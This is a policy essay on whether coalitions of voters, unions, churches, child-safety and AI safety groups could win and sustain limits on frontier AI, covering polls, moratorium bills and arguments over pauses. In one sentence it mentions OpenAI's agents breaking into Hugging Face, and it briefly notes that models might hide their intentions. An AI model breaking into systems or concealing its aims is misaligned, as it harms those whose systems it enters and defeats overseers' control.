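The polls suggest that many opponents would accept such a solution. In a Politico poll cited by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent supported a local data center. Support fell to 23 percent if the center would add $5 to monthly bills and to 12 percent if it would add $50. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, the message that technology companies should pay their fair share beat an argument for building more by 44 points, while the message that the country should slow or stop construction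 beat the same argument by only 4.

Politicians have responded to this pressure. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had supported data centers, and only 24 percent of the state's voters approved of how he was handling them. In July 2026 he and the legislature required data centers to report their energy and water use each year or pay fines of $10,000 a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Inquirer also reported that in August he announced what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation." Companies can follow rules like these and still train larger models.

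The companies can easily afford to meet many of these demands. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover the cost of powering its data centers. If a frontier data center costs $10 billion, paying 1,000 nearby households $50,000 each would add 0.5 percent to the cost.

### Do blocked projects disappear or move?

Local opposition helped block $18 billion of American data center projects and delay $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security firm 10a Labs. These totals do not show how many of the blocked projects reappeared elsewhere.

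Some companies did not give up. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue. The developer redesigned the project to use much less water and continued with it outside the city limits. That October, Microsoft withdrew its plan for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, and said it would look for another site in the region.

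Data center construction spending still reached a record in July 2026. It might have been higher without the opposition, and the figure predates the November votes. But so far opponents seem to have changed where companies build, and sometimes how, much more than they have reduced the total.

Local bans alone would have to be extremely common to limit frontier training. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so over 150 would still allow data centers even if 95 percent refused them. Many of those would lack enough power or water, but the leading companies need only a modest number of very large sites to train frontier models.

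A town's ban on data centers may well last for decades, partly because it does the industry little harm. A developer who can build elsewhere has little reason to fight for its repeal. Freitas-Groff's findings on forgotten policies apply better to such a ban than to a national limit.

### State and national moratoriums

Statewide moratoriums are harder to avoid. New York has a one-year moratorium, and fourteen other states were considering them, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. In Texas, one of the most important states for new data centers, Gina Hinojosa won the race for governor after calling for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a sales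 tax exemption for data centers that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Under proposals like these, a moratorium could end in a settlement, with the industry paying more tax and following more rules.

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would prevent companies from avoiding limits by moving to another state. But President Trump opposes slowing AI development, and overriding a veto would require two-thirds of each house. The building trades' support for data centers divides the Democrats who would have to supply most of those votes.

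If the bill passed, local opponents might not reliably defend it. A homeowner who has already defeated one project gains little from a ban in other states. Companies could also build abroad, and existing data centers would keep running.

### What faith groups have said

Religious leaders are more likely to object to building superhuman AI at all. In May 2025 two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump about AI. They supported tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody can control. Moore and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, later signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

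Larger religious bodies have usually made more general statements. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in 2023 urging caution and respect for human dignity. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) says that humans must be responsible for decisions and condemns weapons that choose their own targets. Pope Leo XIV said he took his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI raised new questions about dignity, justice and labor.

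These statements have not produced a law limiting frontier AI. In 2020 Microsoft and IBM signed the Vatican-backed *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, but its principles are voluntary and cover matters such as transparency and fairness. Churches have succeeded most on technology where they had a definite doctrine, as with the embryo research and cloning bills. Most churches have no such doctrine about how capable a machine may be.

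If faith groups adopted a position in favor of limiting frontier AI, they could defend it for a very long time. A church has buildings, schools, trained clergy and regular donations, and its members meet every week for reasons unrelated to AI. The Catholic Church has kept its 1968 teaching against artificial contraception for nearly sixty years. But most American Catholics consider contraception morally acceptable, so a church can hold a position for generations without persuading its own members. The share of American adults who belong to a church, synagogue or mosque has also fallen, from 70 percent in 1999 to 47 percent in 2020, according to Gallup.

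### What child-safety groups have won

Parents' groups have won more than churches have, mostly limits on chatbots for children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. A year later the company announced it would bar minors from open-ended conversations. California passed a law in 2025 that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill backed by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group.

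Child-safety groups have also helped preserve the states' power to regulate AI. Few politicians want to oppose state regulation of chatbots in front of grieving parents. The groups joined the broad opposition to a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill.

Mothers Against Drunk Driving shows how long such a movement can last. Candace Lightner founded it in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter, and in 1984 Congress pressed the states to raise the drinking age to 21 by threatening to withhold highway money. Every state still has that drinking age. The group has local chapters, and it keeps gaining members because drunk drivers still kill people every year. Chatbots may also keep harming children under a limit on frontier AI, so these groups would not necessarily fade if the limit worked.

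Their aims are narrower than limiting frontier AI, however. A company can satisfy many parents by checking users' ages and making its chatbot safer. In January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI combined their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. The partnership may have improved the rules OpenAI was willing to accept, but it also shows that a leading AI company can work comfortably with an influential critic.

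### Who pays for safety advocacy?

Organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute do want limits on development itself. They have the technical knowledge to argue about a compute threshold, and their members' convictions make them hard to buy off. But they have no large dues-paying membership, so they depend on a few rich donors.

Much of that money comes from older technology fortunes. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been the largest funder of AI safety work, mainly with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype and the institute, is another major donor.

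Some of these donors also own parts of AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Anthropic's co-founders may add much more money, since Amodei wrote in January 2026 that they had all pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. It is unclear how much will go to AI safety, and donors who built Anthropic may prefer to fund research on safer models rather than a campaign for a halt.

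A donor can own AI shares and still sincerely want restraint, but achieving it would leave the donor less money to defend it. If a foundation had 60 percent of its assets in AI shares and a limit halved their value, the foundation would lose 30 percent of its assets just as the companies began their campaign for repeal.

Selling the shares would mostly solve this problem. The Ford Foundation sold its Ford Motor Company shares between 1956 and 1974, which ended its dependence on the carmaker. A $1 billion endowment invested in other industries could spend 5 percent, or $50 million, a year for decades. One such endowment could not match the industry's super PACs during an election, but it could pay lawyers, researchers and lobbyists between elections. Its trustees would still have to care about AI after its donors had died.

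### How these groups fare on the four tests

| | Gains from a limit on development | Can organize and pay | Hard to buy off | Keeps its power as AI advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Yes, if the danger is real | Only briefly, around elections | Many might accept lower bills or useful products | Yes, while elections remain free |
| Homeowners near proposed sites | Only incidentally | Very well, but locally | No, since companies can pay or move | Yes, unless states override zoning |
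| Electricity customers | No, if companies cover the costs | Through state advocates | No | Yes, while states regulate rates |
| Faith groups | Yes, where they object to superhuman AI itself | Very well | Yes | Probably, if they keep their members |
| Child-safety groups | Seldom | Well | Safer products may satisfy them | Probably |
| Safety organizations | Yes | While donors support them | Mostly | Depends on the donors |

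A person who lost a job to AI would still have the right to vote and to speak at a zoning hearing. This gives voters and neighbors an advantage over unions.

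## Could these groups act as one coalition?

Between 2025 and late 2026, unions, child-safety groups, religious conservatives and AI safety organizations together helped prevent Congress from overriding state AI laws. Many of them also signed a declaration calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but they have yet to get a limit on frontier AI passed.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of this preemption said fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

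Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected to the ban because they wanted to keep their states' powers. Parents' groups defended laws on chatbots, unions defended laws on automated decisions at work, and musicians defended a Tennessee law against AI copies of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, but abandoned it after critics said the exemptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

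The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, because even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that the campaign worked because senators believed the public anger was genuine. Leicht says populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon contributed far more than PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful models.

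### The preemption fight since then

Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They wanted to attach preemption to the annual defense bill but had to drop it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. On December 11, President Trump instead signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws.

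Blocking a bill in Congress did not protect the states from pressure over their AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft *Great American AI Act* that would have required frontier developers to publish safety information, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and work with independent verifiers (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development, though not its use, for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*,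 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption of state laws made it worse than nothing.

Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats all attacked the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, which ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht notes in *The Flood* that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. He argues that the group's allies would never have traded state laws for narrow safety rules. If he is right, the alliance limited which bargains a safety group could accept.

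Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not exceed. The original text would have barred new state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan announced that states could keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opponents had refused to accept the original bill and were then offered a better one, although the election may have contributed as much to the change as their campaign did. The bill's main provisions would not stop a developer from training a stronger model.

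### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute brought many of the same groups to New Orleans in early 2026 to agree on what they wanted. In March they published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute counts 33 principles in it (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*), but Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34.

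The signers from labor include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals also signed. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck joined from the right, and Ralph Nader and Progressive Democrats of America from the left. The list also includes PauseAI, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over her son's death. No construction union is listed.

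Many of the principles concern use, such as labels on AI-generated content and protection for children. Three would restrain development:

- Nobody could develop superintelligence without broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.
- Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before development, by a body with the power to prohibit them.
- Nobody could design AI systems that improve themselves autonomously.

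The Declaration does not mention a compute threshold, data centers or a treaty, so its signers could agree on superintelligence without deciding who would have to stop building what. This also made it easier for unions to sign, since a clause on data centers would have put them in conflict with the building trades.

Since then, they have mostly worked together on other issues. In April, leaders of many large unions appeared with Senator Sanders and called for an equitable rollout of AI with workers in charge, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Sanders was then campaigning for a data center moratorium. The Economic Policy Institute has published a letter urging Congress to act for workers, signed by the AFL-CIO, the Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation and an interfaith investors' group. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up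 to $8 million on advertising in five states.

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would write the Declaration's main prohibition into law. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported endorsements from experts and from employees of AI companies. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." Some models already on sale might meet that definition, so the bill could be much stricter than its title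 suggests.

### Leicht's argument against a broad coalition

Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a campaign for a pause. He wrote it soon after Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez announced their data center bill in March 2026.

Groups that disagree about nearly everything could unite against preemption because they only had to block a bill. To pass a pause, they would have to write one, which means agreeing on what the pause covers, how long it lasts and what ends it.

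He also thinks a pause could not pass without nearly all of them, because it has little support in the political center. Ideas shared by the populist left and right, such as caps on credit card interest, rarely get through the Senate. Within hours, moderate Democrats attacked the data center bill as "idiocy" and "China First." Others could now condemn the bill to prove they were not against technology.

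If the coalition formed, the groups worried about catastrophe would have little control over the policy details, because groups concerned about jobs, inequality or the environment have larger constituencies and stronger lobbies. Safety advocates might get a pause without a ban on chip exports, or rules on releasing models without any limit on what companies develop internally.

Legislators would want a victory before the 2028 presidential primaries, but an enforceable treaty could take many years. Leicht therefore expects them to pass a domestic halt first and promise to deal with other countries later.

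Leicht considers a halt in the United States alone worse than no halt. Chips, money and researchers would move to other countries, and a single country that refused to join a later treaty could become the new center of development. Americans would lose their influence over the technology without stopping it. He also likes much about the present situation, in which several private companies share the lead, democracies control most of the supply chain, and a shortage of computing power keeps progress gradual. He would start with transparency rules and independent audits, and add narrower limits as the audits revealed problems.

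In his earlier essay, he also warns that a movement could get stuck on an outdated demand. If supporters had organized around a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, he writes, the demand would be unworkable today. A large coalition might also be slow to demand the regular cuts a compute threshold needs.

### How supporters of a broad campaign reply

PauseAI is trying to build a constituency before a halt is politically possible. A serious accident could change within weeks what Congress is willing to do, and an organization that started recruiting only then would be too late. European activists, for example, were ready to exploit mad cow disease when genetically modified crops arrived. After such an accident, the coalition might not have to legislate in ordinary election-year politics, as Leicht assumes it would. However, polls on the pace of AI barely moved after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging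 Face, so an accident might have to be much worse than that to change what Congress will do. It would also put legislators under pressure to act quickly, and Leicht expects them to leave out the treaty under that pressure.

Another reply is that the groups already agree about concentrated power. In Hardin's announcement, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, warned of power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines." A union that fears employers, a church that fears for human dignity and a researcher who fears losing control of AI can all object to a few companies deciding everyone's future. On this view, concerns about jobs and electricity would not crowd out concern about catastrophe, because one rule could address them all.

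But people who dislike concentrated power may want more AI developers, which would make a limit harder to enforce. Senator John Hickenlooper, a moderate Democrat, wrote to two candidates for Senate majority leader in November, proposing in a single sentence to promote competition and open-source AI and to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). A compute threshold would also give governments great power over chips and researchers, which signers who care most about individual liberty might resist.

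Some safety advocates say they have no realistic alternative to seeking broad public support. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes their view that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and that no Democrat can win a majority against labor, child-safety groups and public opinion. This view conflicts with his assumption that experts could get useful safety rules through smaller deals. Trahan's concession on state laws came after a broad campaign, which supports the advocates, but only on rules about transparency and audits, because neither version of the bill limited training.

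Hickenlooper's letter also weakens Leicht's claim that no moderates would adopt a milder form of a pause, because Hickenlooper is a moderate and he raised a limit on development. His letter combined concerns about lost entry-level jobs, electricity bills and catastrophic risk. Senator Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, replied with a plan for independent evaluations, legal liability and stronger export controls (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A limit on development was not one of the plan's main elements.

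### Must a domestic halt come before a treaty?

The history of CFCs offers some evidence against Leicht's sequence. The United States banned most CFC aerosols nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and American producers later preferred a treaty because it would bind their foreign competitors. An American halt on AI might give American AI companies a reason to want an international one. But DuPont, one of the CFC producers, expected to sell substitutes. An AI company without a comparable product would probably find it easier to lobby for repeal.

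Congress could also make a halt conditional. The 1992 law on nuclear testing let the United States resume if another country tested, and an AI law could suspend the limit if inspectors found large forbidden training runs abroad. Leicht objects that hurried legislators would leave out such details. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders' office. This is fairly close to the promise Leicht predicted.

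### Blocking could also protect a limit

Leicht's point about blocking also applies to repeals. Most bills, including repeals, need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators can stop them. Unions, churches and safety groups could fight a repeal without agreeing on why they support the limit. Opponents of genetically modified crops had this advantage in Europe, where governments had to approve each new crop and five governments could hold up approvals.

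How long a coalition can preserve a limit therefore depends heavily on how the law ends. The data center moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it, so supporters could keep it in force by blocking repeal bills. The pause in the superintelligence bill would end once the new department had set up its rules and review process. A president who opposed the pause could appoint officials to do this quickly, without needing a bill that a coalition in Congress could block.

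Passing such a law is much harder. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even if all 56 supported a halt, they would need four Republicans to pass it and 11 to override a veto. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders will try again in January with a Democratic majority. The House version of the data center moratorium had nine Democratic co-sponsors when it was introduced, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

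Blocking also cannot tighten a compute threshold, fund its inspectors or make a president enforce it.

### Which measures each group supports

The table shows the public positions of each group's main organizations. "In principle" means that some of them signed the Declaration, which includes the idea but no detailed plan. "None known" may mean that the organizations are indifferent or that nobody has asked them.

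| Group | Compute threshold | Data center moratorium | Licensing of developers | Limit on self-improvement | Use limits | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions outside construction | None known | Split | In principle | In principle | Support | None known |
| Construction unions | None known | Oppose | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Licensed professions | None known | None known | None known | None known | Support | None known |
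| Copyright owners | None known | None known | None known | None known | Mostly want payment | None known |
| OpenAI | None known | Oppose | Supported in 2023, opposed in 2025 | None known | Some support | Proposed an international agency in 2023 |
| Anthropic | Opposes a halt | None known | Wants required audits | Support | Some support | Wants safety cooperation with China |
| Trump administration | Opposes slowing AI | Oppose | Oppose | None known | Opposes many state laws | Discussing guardrails with China |
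| Chinese government | None known | None known | None known | None known | Support | Open to cooperation |
| Neighbors of data centers | None known | Support locally | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Faith groups | None known | None known | In principle | In principle | Support | The Vatican called for one in 2023 |
| Child-safety groups | None known | None known | In principle | In principle | Support | None known |
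| Safety organizations | Support | Some support | Support | Support | Support | Support |

Only the safety organizations have asked for a compute threshold. Use limits have the widest support.

A data center moratorium has the most active supporters and the best-organized opponents of any measure that would slow frontier development. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, called for a national moratorium in 2025, and hundreds of organizations later did the same, as Truthout reported. The industry's Data Center Coalition warned that a moratorium could lead to rationing of digital services (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and construction unions also oppose it.

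### A limit on AI that improves itself

A limit on recursive self-improvement has fewer active supporters but also fewer open opponents. Teachers, actors, evangelical leaders and safety groups endorsed the idea in the Declaration. Amodei's proposed speed limits have the same aim, and Hickenlooper wants the Senate to consider a ban. Construction unions would have little reason to object, because companies could still build data centers and sell their existing models.

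Such a limit could slow development considerably. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as Cotra thinks is likely, a rule that removed all of that help would make a year's progress take about two years. Algorithms would also improve more slowly. If they improved at half the rate, the computation needed to match a given model would fall about 2.4-fold each year instead of sixfold. The computation needed to match a 10²⁶ model would then fall below a ceiling of 10²⁴ in about five years instead of 2.6.

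Supporters would still have to decide what to prohibit. If they banned AI from improving itself autonomously, a company could have an engineer approve each experiment and claim to comply. A useful rule might instead cap the share of research that AI performs, but inspectors would need access to companies' internal systems to verify that they follow it. Anthropic, a leading AI company, has proposed part of this monitoring.

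The supporters also want different things from the limit. Anthropic wants development to continue at a pace that people can oversee, while PauseAI wants training of the most powerful models to stop. For the unions and churches, limiting self-improvement is one of 33 principles, and they have put far more effort into jobs and children's safety. Leicht would expect them to give up that principle first in a negotiation.

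## Would the coalition gain or lose power as AI advances?

A coalition that won a limit on frontier AI would have to defend it while the industry, the labor market and people's savings kept changing. Some writers expect a halt to be very hard to end once it starts, while others expect its supporters to lose power every year. Timing explains much of the disagreement, because most trends that would weaken the coalition would weaken it more before a limit takes effect than after.

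### Why a temporary halt might become permanent

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of an indefinite halt, which he defined as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. (He is not Peter Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window*.) He defined advanced AI as a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, meant the estimate as a warning because he thought such a halt would probably do more harm than good.

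He described three ways it could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could make the rules so strict that nobody could comply at a profit, which is roughly how he explains the lack of new nuclear plants in the United States. Or they could adopt a short pause and keep extending it.

He thought a pause would naturally be extended because nobody can prove that a model is safe if it might be hiding its intentions. A pause that ended only with such proof could last for decades. He also expected people with other motives to take over the pause, including workers who feared for their jobs and people who preferred things as they were.

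Ending a pause could also become more dangerous the longer it lasts. Chips would keep improving, so developers who resumed training might make years of progress almost overnight. Legislators who foresaw that jump might extend the pause again, but the same jump would make repeal more valuable to the companies. A longer pause would therefore give both sides more reason to fight, and it is unclear which would win.

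His historical examples are mixed. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became a permanent phaseout, but the country already had a phaseout law and a party founded partly to oppose nuclear power. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he also counts among those that became law, collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and governments signed a partial test ban treaty two years later. He expected workers to extend a pause on AI, but their unions have mostly asked for rules on employers instead.

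### Does a long halt need a police state?

Matthew Barnett also argued that keeping a halt for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called this conclusion uncertain. Any country that broke the agreement could become immensely rich, and governments have not even eliminated tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward.

Enforcement would also get harder as computing got cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, a ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would lose its effect in seven to ten years, although a ban on making chips would presumably slow the fall in price. One argument, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, is that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The draft treaty by Scher and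 colleagues sets its ceiling at the same number of operations. If the argument is right, governments would eventually have to monitor small clusters everywhere and suppress research that scientists now publish freely.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) replied that ordinary regulation has stalled whole technologies without a police state. No American reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical, while the rest of the economy grew. The essay also notes that opposition from scientists and activists has largely prevented research on cooling the planet artificially, and that regulators rarely allow vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

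Its explanation is that innovation is fragile. Most new work in an industry comes from one or a few cities, and a cluster destroyed by regulation usually does not reappear in another country. Algorithmic progress would also slow as investors and researchers moved to other fields. Slower progress would ease the main problem with a compute threshold.

Nuclear power is a weaker precedent than it looks, because American utilities could burn coal and gas instead and supply the same electricity. China has also built dozens of reactors since American construction stalled. Its frontier AI developers are already only months behind the American ones, so strict American rules alone would leave a capable competitor. The case for lasting limits is stronger if an agreement covers both countries, because few other places have the chips and researchers to restart frontier development.

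AI Impacts and Matthew Barnett disagree less about a pause lasting decades than about one lasting 1,000 years. An AI Impacts essay says that most of its evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and that Barnett thinks existing institutions might manage a pause of that length. According to the essay, even a police state probably could not last 1,000 years unless each generation persuaded the next that it was worth keeping.

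A commenter on the 2023 essay added that people would give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. That makes the police state less likely, but it also means supporters of restraint would lose the limit.

### The race between lawmakers and the industry

*Regulating AI* (2025), by the Stanford political economist Steven Callander, gives a reason to expect the coalition to weaken. It describes a race between policymakers learning how to regulate a new technology and an industry learning how to stop them. When a technology is familiar, a government can pass good rules before the industry becomes powerful. But nobody yet knows what good rules for AI would be. People discover most harms only by using the technology, and widespread use makes the industry larger. By the time policymakers know which rules to pass, the industry may be powerful enough to block them.

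In Callander's account, an industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver. That depends on how many people work in it or supply it, how much the public sympathizes with its message, how much money it has, and where its supporters live, given the electoral rules. Market power adds to all four, but not in direct proportion.

By late 2026 the AI industry had gained in some of these ways and lost in others. It had more money than ever, and the construction unions had brought it supporters in many states. But a finished data center employs few people, so the industry has to keep building to keep those supporters' votes. Its message had become such a liability that its largest super PAC avoided most competitive elections. Growth had made the industry both richer and less popular, which does not fit a simple version of the race.

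A limit could make the industry less unpopular. Much of its unpopularity comes from construction, layoffs and accidents, and a successful halt would reduce all three. Companies could then present themselves as providers of familiar, useful products, held back by an outdated rule.

A halt would also give policymakers time to understand current models, though they would learn little about the stronger ones that nobody was allowed to build. AI would become more like the stable technology that Callander thinks is easy to regulate. This favors adopting a limit before lawmakers know exactly what they need over waiting for conclusive evidence.

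### Dependence on AI

As companies, armies and households come to rely on AI, they have more to lose from any rule that threatens to take it away. Peter Barnett considers this dependence difficult to reverse, but AI companies' political influence reversible. He adds that the public could come to support AI if it makes medical discoveries, replaces dangerous work or becomes part of people's personal lives. AI companies could also campaign on benefits they expect only from future models, and use their own models to make the campaign more persuasive.

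However, people come to depend on the models they have. An accountant who can't work without a chatbot has a strong reason to oppose a ban on chatbots, but a much weaker reason to oppose a limit on training new models that lets her keep the one she uses. For this reason, Peter Barnett recommends letting people keep using existing models. Dependence therefore threatens limits on use more than limits on training, provided that voters believe the two are separate.

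Military and security agencies are an exception, because the AI they need depends on what their rivals have. A model that protects a power grid today may be useless against an attacker with a stronger one. These agencies would accept a ceiling only as long as they trusted their rivals to comply with it too.

### Retirement savings

Many Americans now have a financial stake in AI companies without having chosen one. Lee (2026), in *Your 401k Is Propping Up the AI Bubble*, calls them "a structural constituency for AI capital." Since 2006, the law has encouraged employers to enroll workers automatically in 401(k) retirement plans. The money usually goes into target-date funds, which shift from stocks to bonds as a worker ages. The stock portion largely follows the market, so it puts the most money into the most valuable companies.

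Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*, reports that ten companies, mostly technology giants, make up about 39 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that five of them make up 29 percent. About two-thirds of savers with 401(k)s at Fidelity, a large provider, keep all their 401(k) savings in a target-date fund.

The developers themselves are now joining the indexes. Anthropic sold shares to the public in mid-November 2026 and will enter the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Its weight will be small at first because indexes count only the shares the public can buy, which Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) put at 5 to 7 percent of the total. Those shares are worth $50 billion to $105 billion at the reported valuation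 of $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and the amount will grow as insiders sell.

Lee argues that this exposure protects the industry even without lobbying, because no senator wants to explain to voters why a new rule shrank their retirement accounts. It also gives workers conflicting interests, since an office worker whom AI may replace can own shares that rise when employers expect to replace office workers.

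*US households hold record wealth, but AI poses a $27 trillion risk* (Randall, 2026) reports an estimate by the insurer Allianz that a 25 percent fall in the S&P 500 could cost American households about $27 trillion, or 14 percent of their net worth. But the richest tenth of households own 87.3 percent of the shares and mutual funds that households hold. Of every $1 trillion that households lost on these holdings, the other 90 percent would lose $127 billion, or roughly $1,000 per household. Pension accounts are less unequal, though the richest tenth still hold more than 55 percent of the money in plans like 401(k)s.

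An ordinary saver is also less exposed to the largest companies than the index is, because target-date funds hold bonds and foreign shares too. If half of a $100,000 account follows the S&P 500, about $19,500 is in the ten largest companies. A limit on AI that cut their value by 30 percent would cost the saver $5,850. That is enough to make someone angry, but markets often move by that much for other reasons. On November 20, 2026, the S&P 500 closed 11.6 percent below its October record without any new limit on AI.

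Savings invested in shares are a bigger obstacle to passing a limit than to keeping one. Share prices would fall when investors realized the limit was coming. Ten years later, prices would already reflect it, and people who had invested after the fall would have lost nothing. Repeal would offer them a gain, but people usually fight harder to avoid a loss than to win a gain of the same size. Scheduled cuts to a compute threshold would have a similar advantage over surprise cuts, because investors could account for them from the start.

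Governments could also reduce the exposure first. Lee suggests larger public pensions, clearer warnings about concentrated funds, and funds that give every company equal weight. In an equal-weight fund of 500 companies, the ten largest would account for 2 percent of the money instead of 39 percent.

### Would people lose their political leverage?

A more radical argument is that AI could make citizens unimportant to their governments. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares a future in which AI does most work with states that live on oil money. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. A government funded by oil has less reason to, and one funded by AI would be in the same position. Companies would also stop paying people whose work they no longer needed.

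Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument to society as a whole. It argues that human influence over governments and economies could shrink gradually, without any sudden takeover, as AI outperforms people in more roles. This would badly weaken a coalition defending a limit. Unions would lose strikes as a source of leverage, and voters might keep their elections, but the results would matter less.

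The argument depends on several steps, some better supported than others. AI would first have to replace most human work. The evidence so far shows fewer jobs for young people in occupations exposed to AI, which is far short of that. Government revenue would then have to come mainly from AI. In fiscal year 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than 80 percent of American federal revenue, so the government still depends heavily on people's earnings.

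The next step in the argument is that governments would stop listening to people they did not need. Retired Americans are a counterexample. Few of them work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their benefits because retirees vote. The comparison is imperfect because retirees live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire too.

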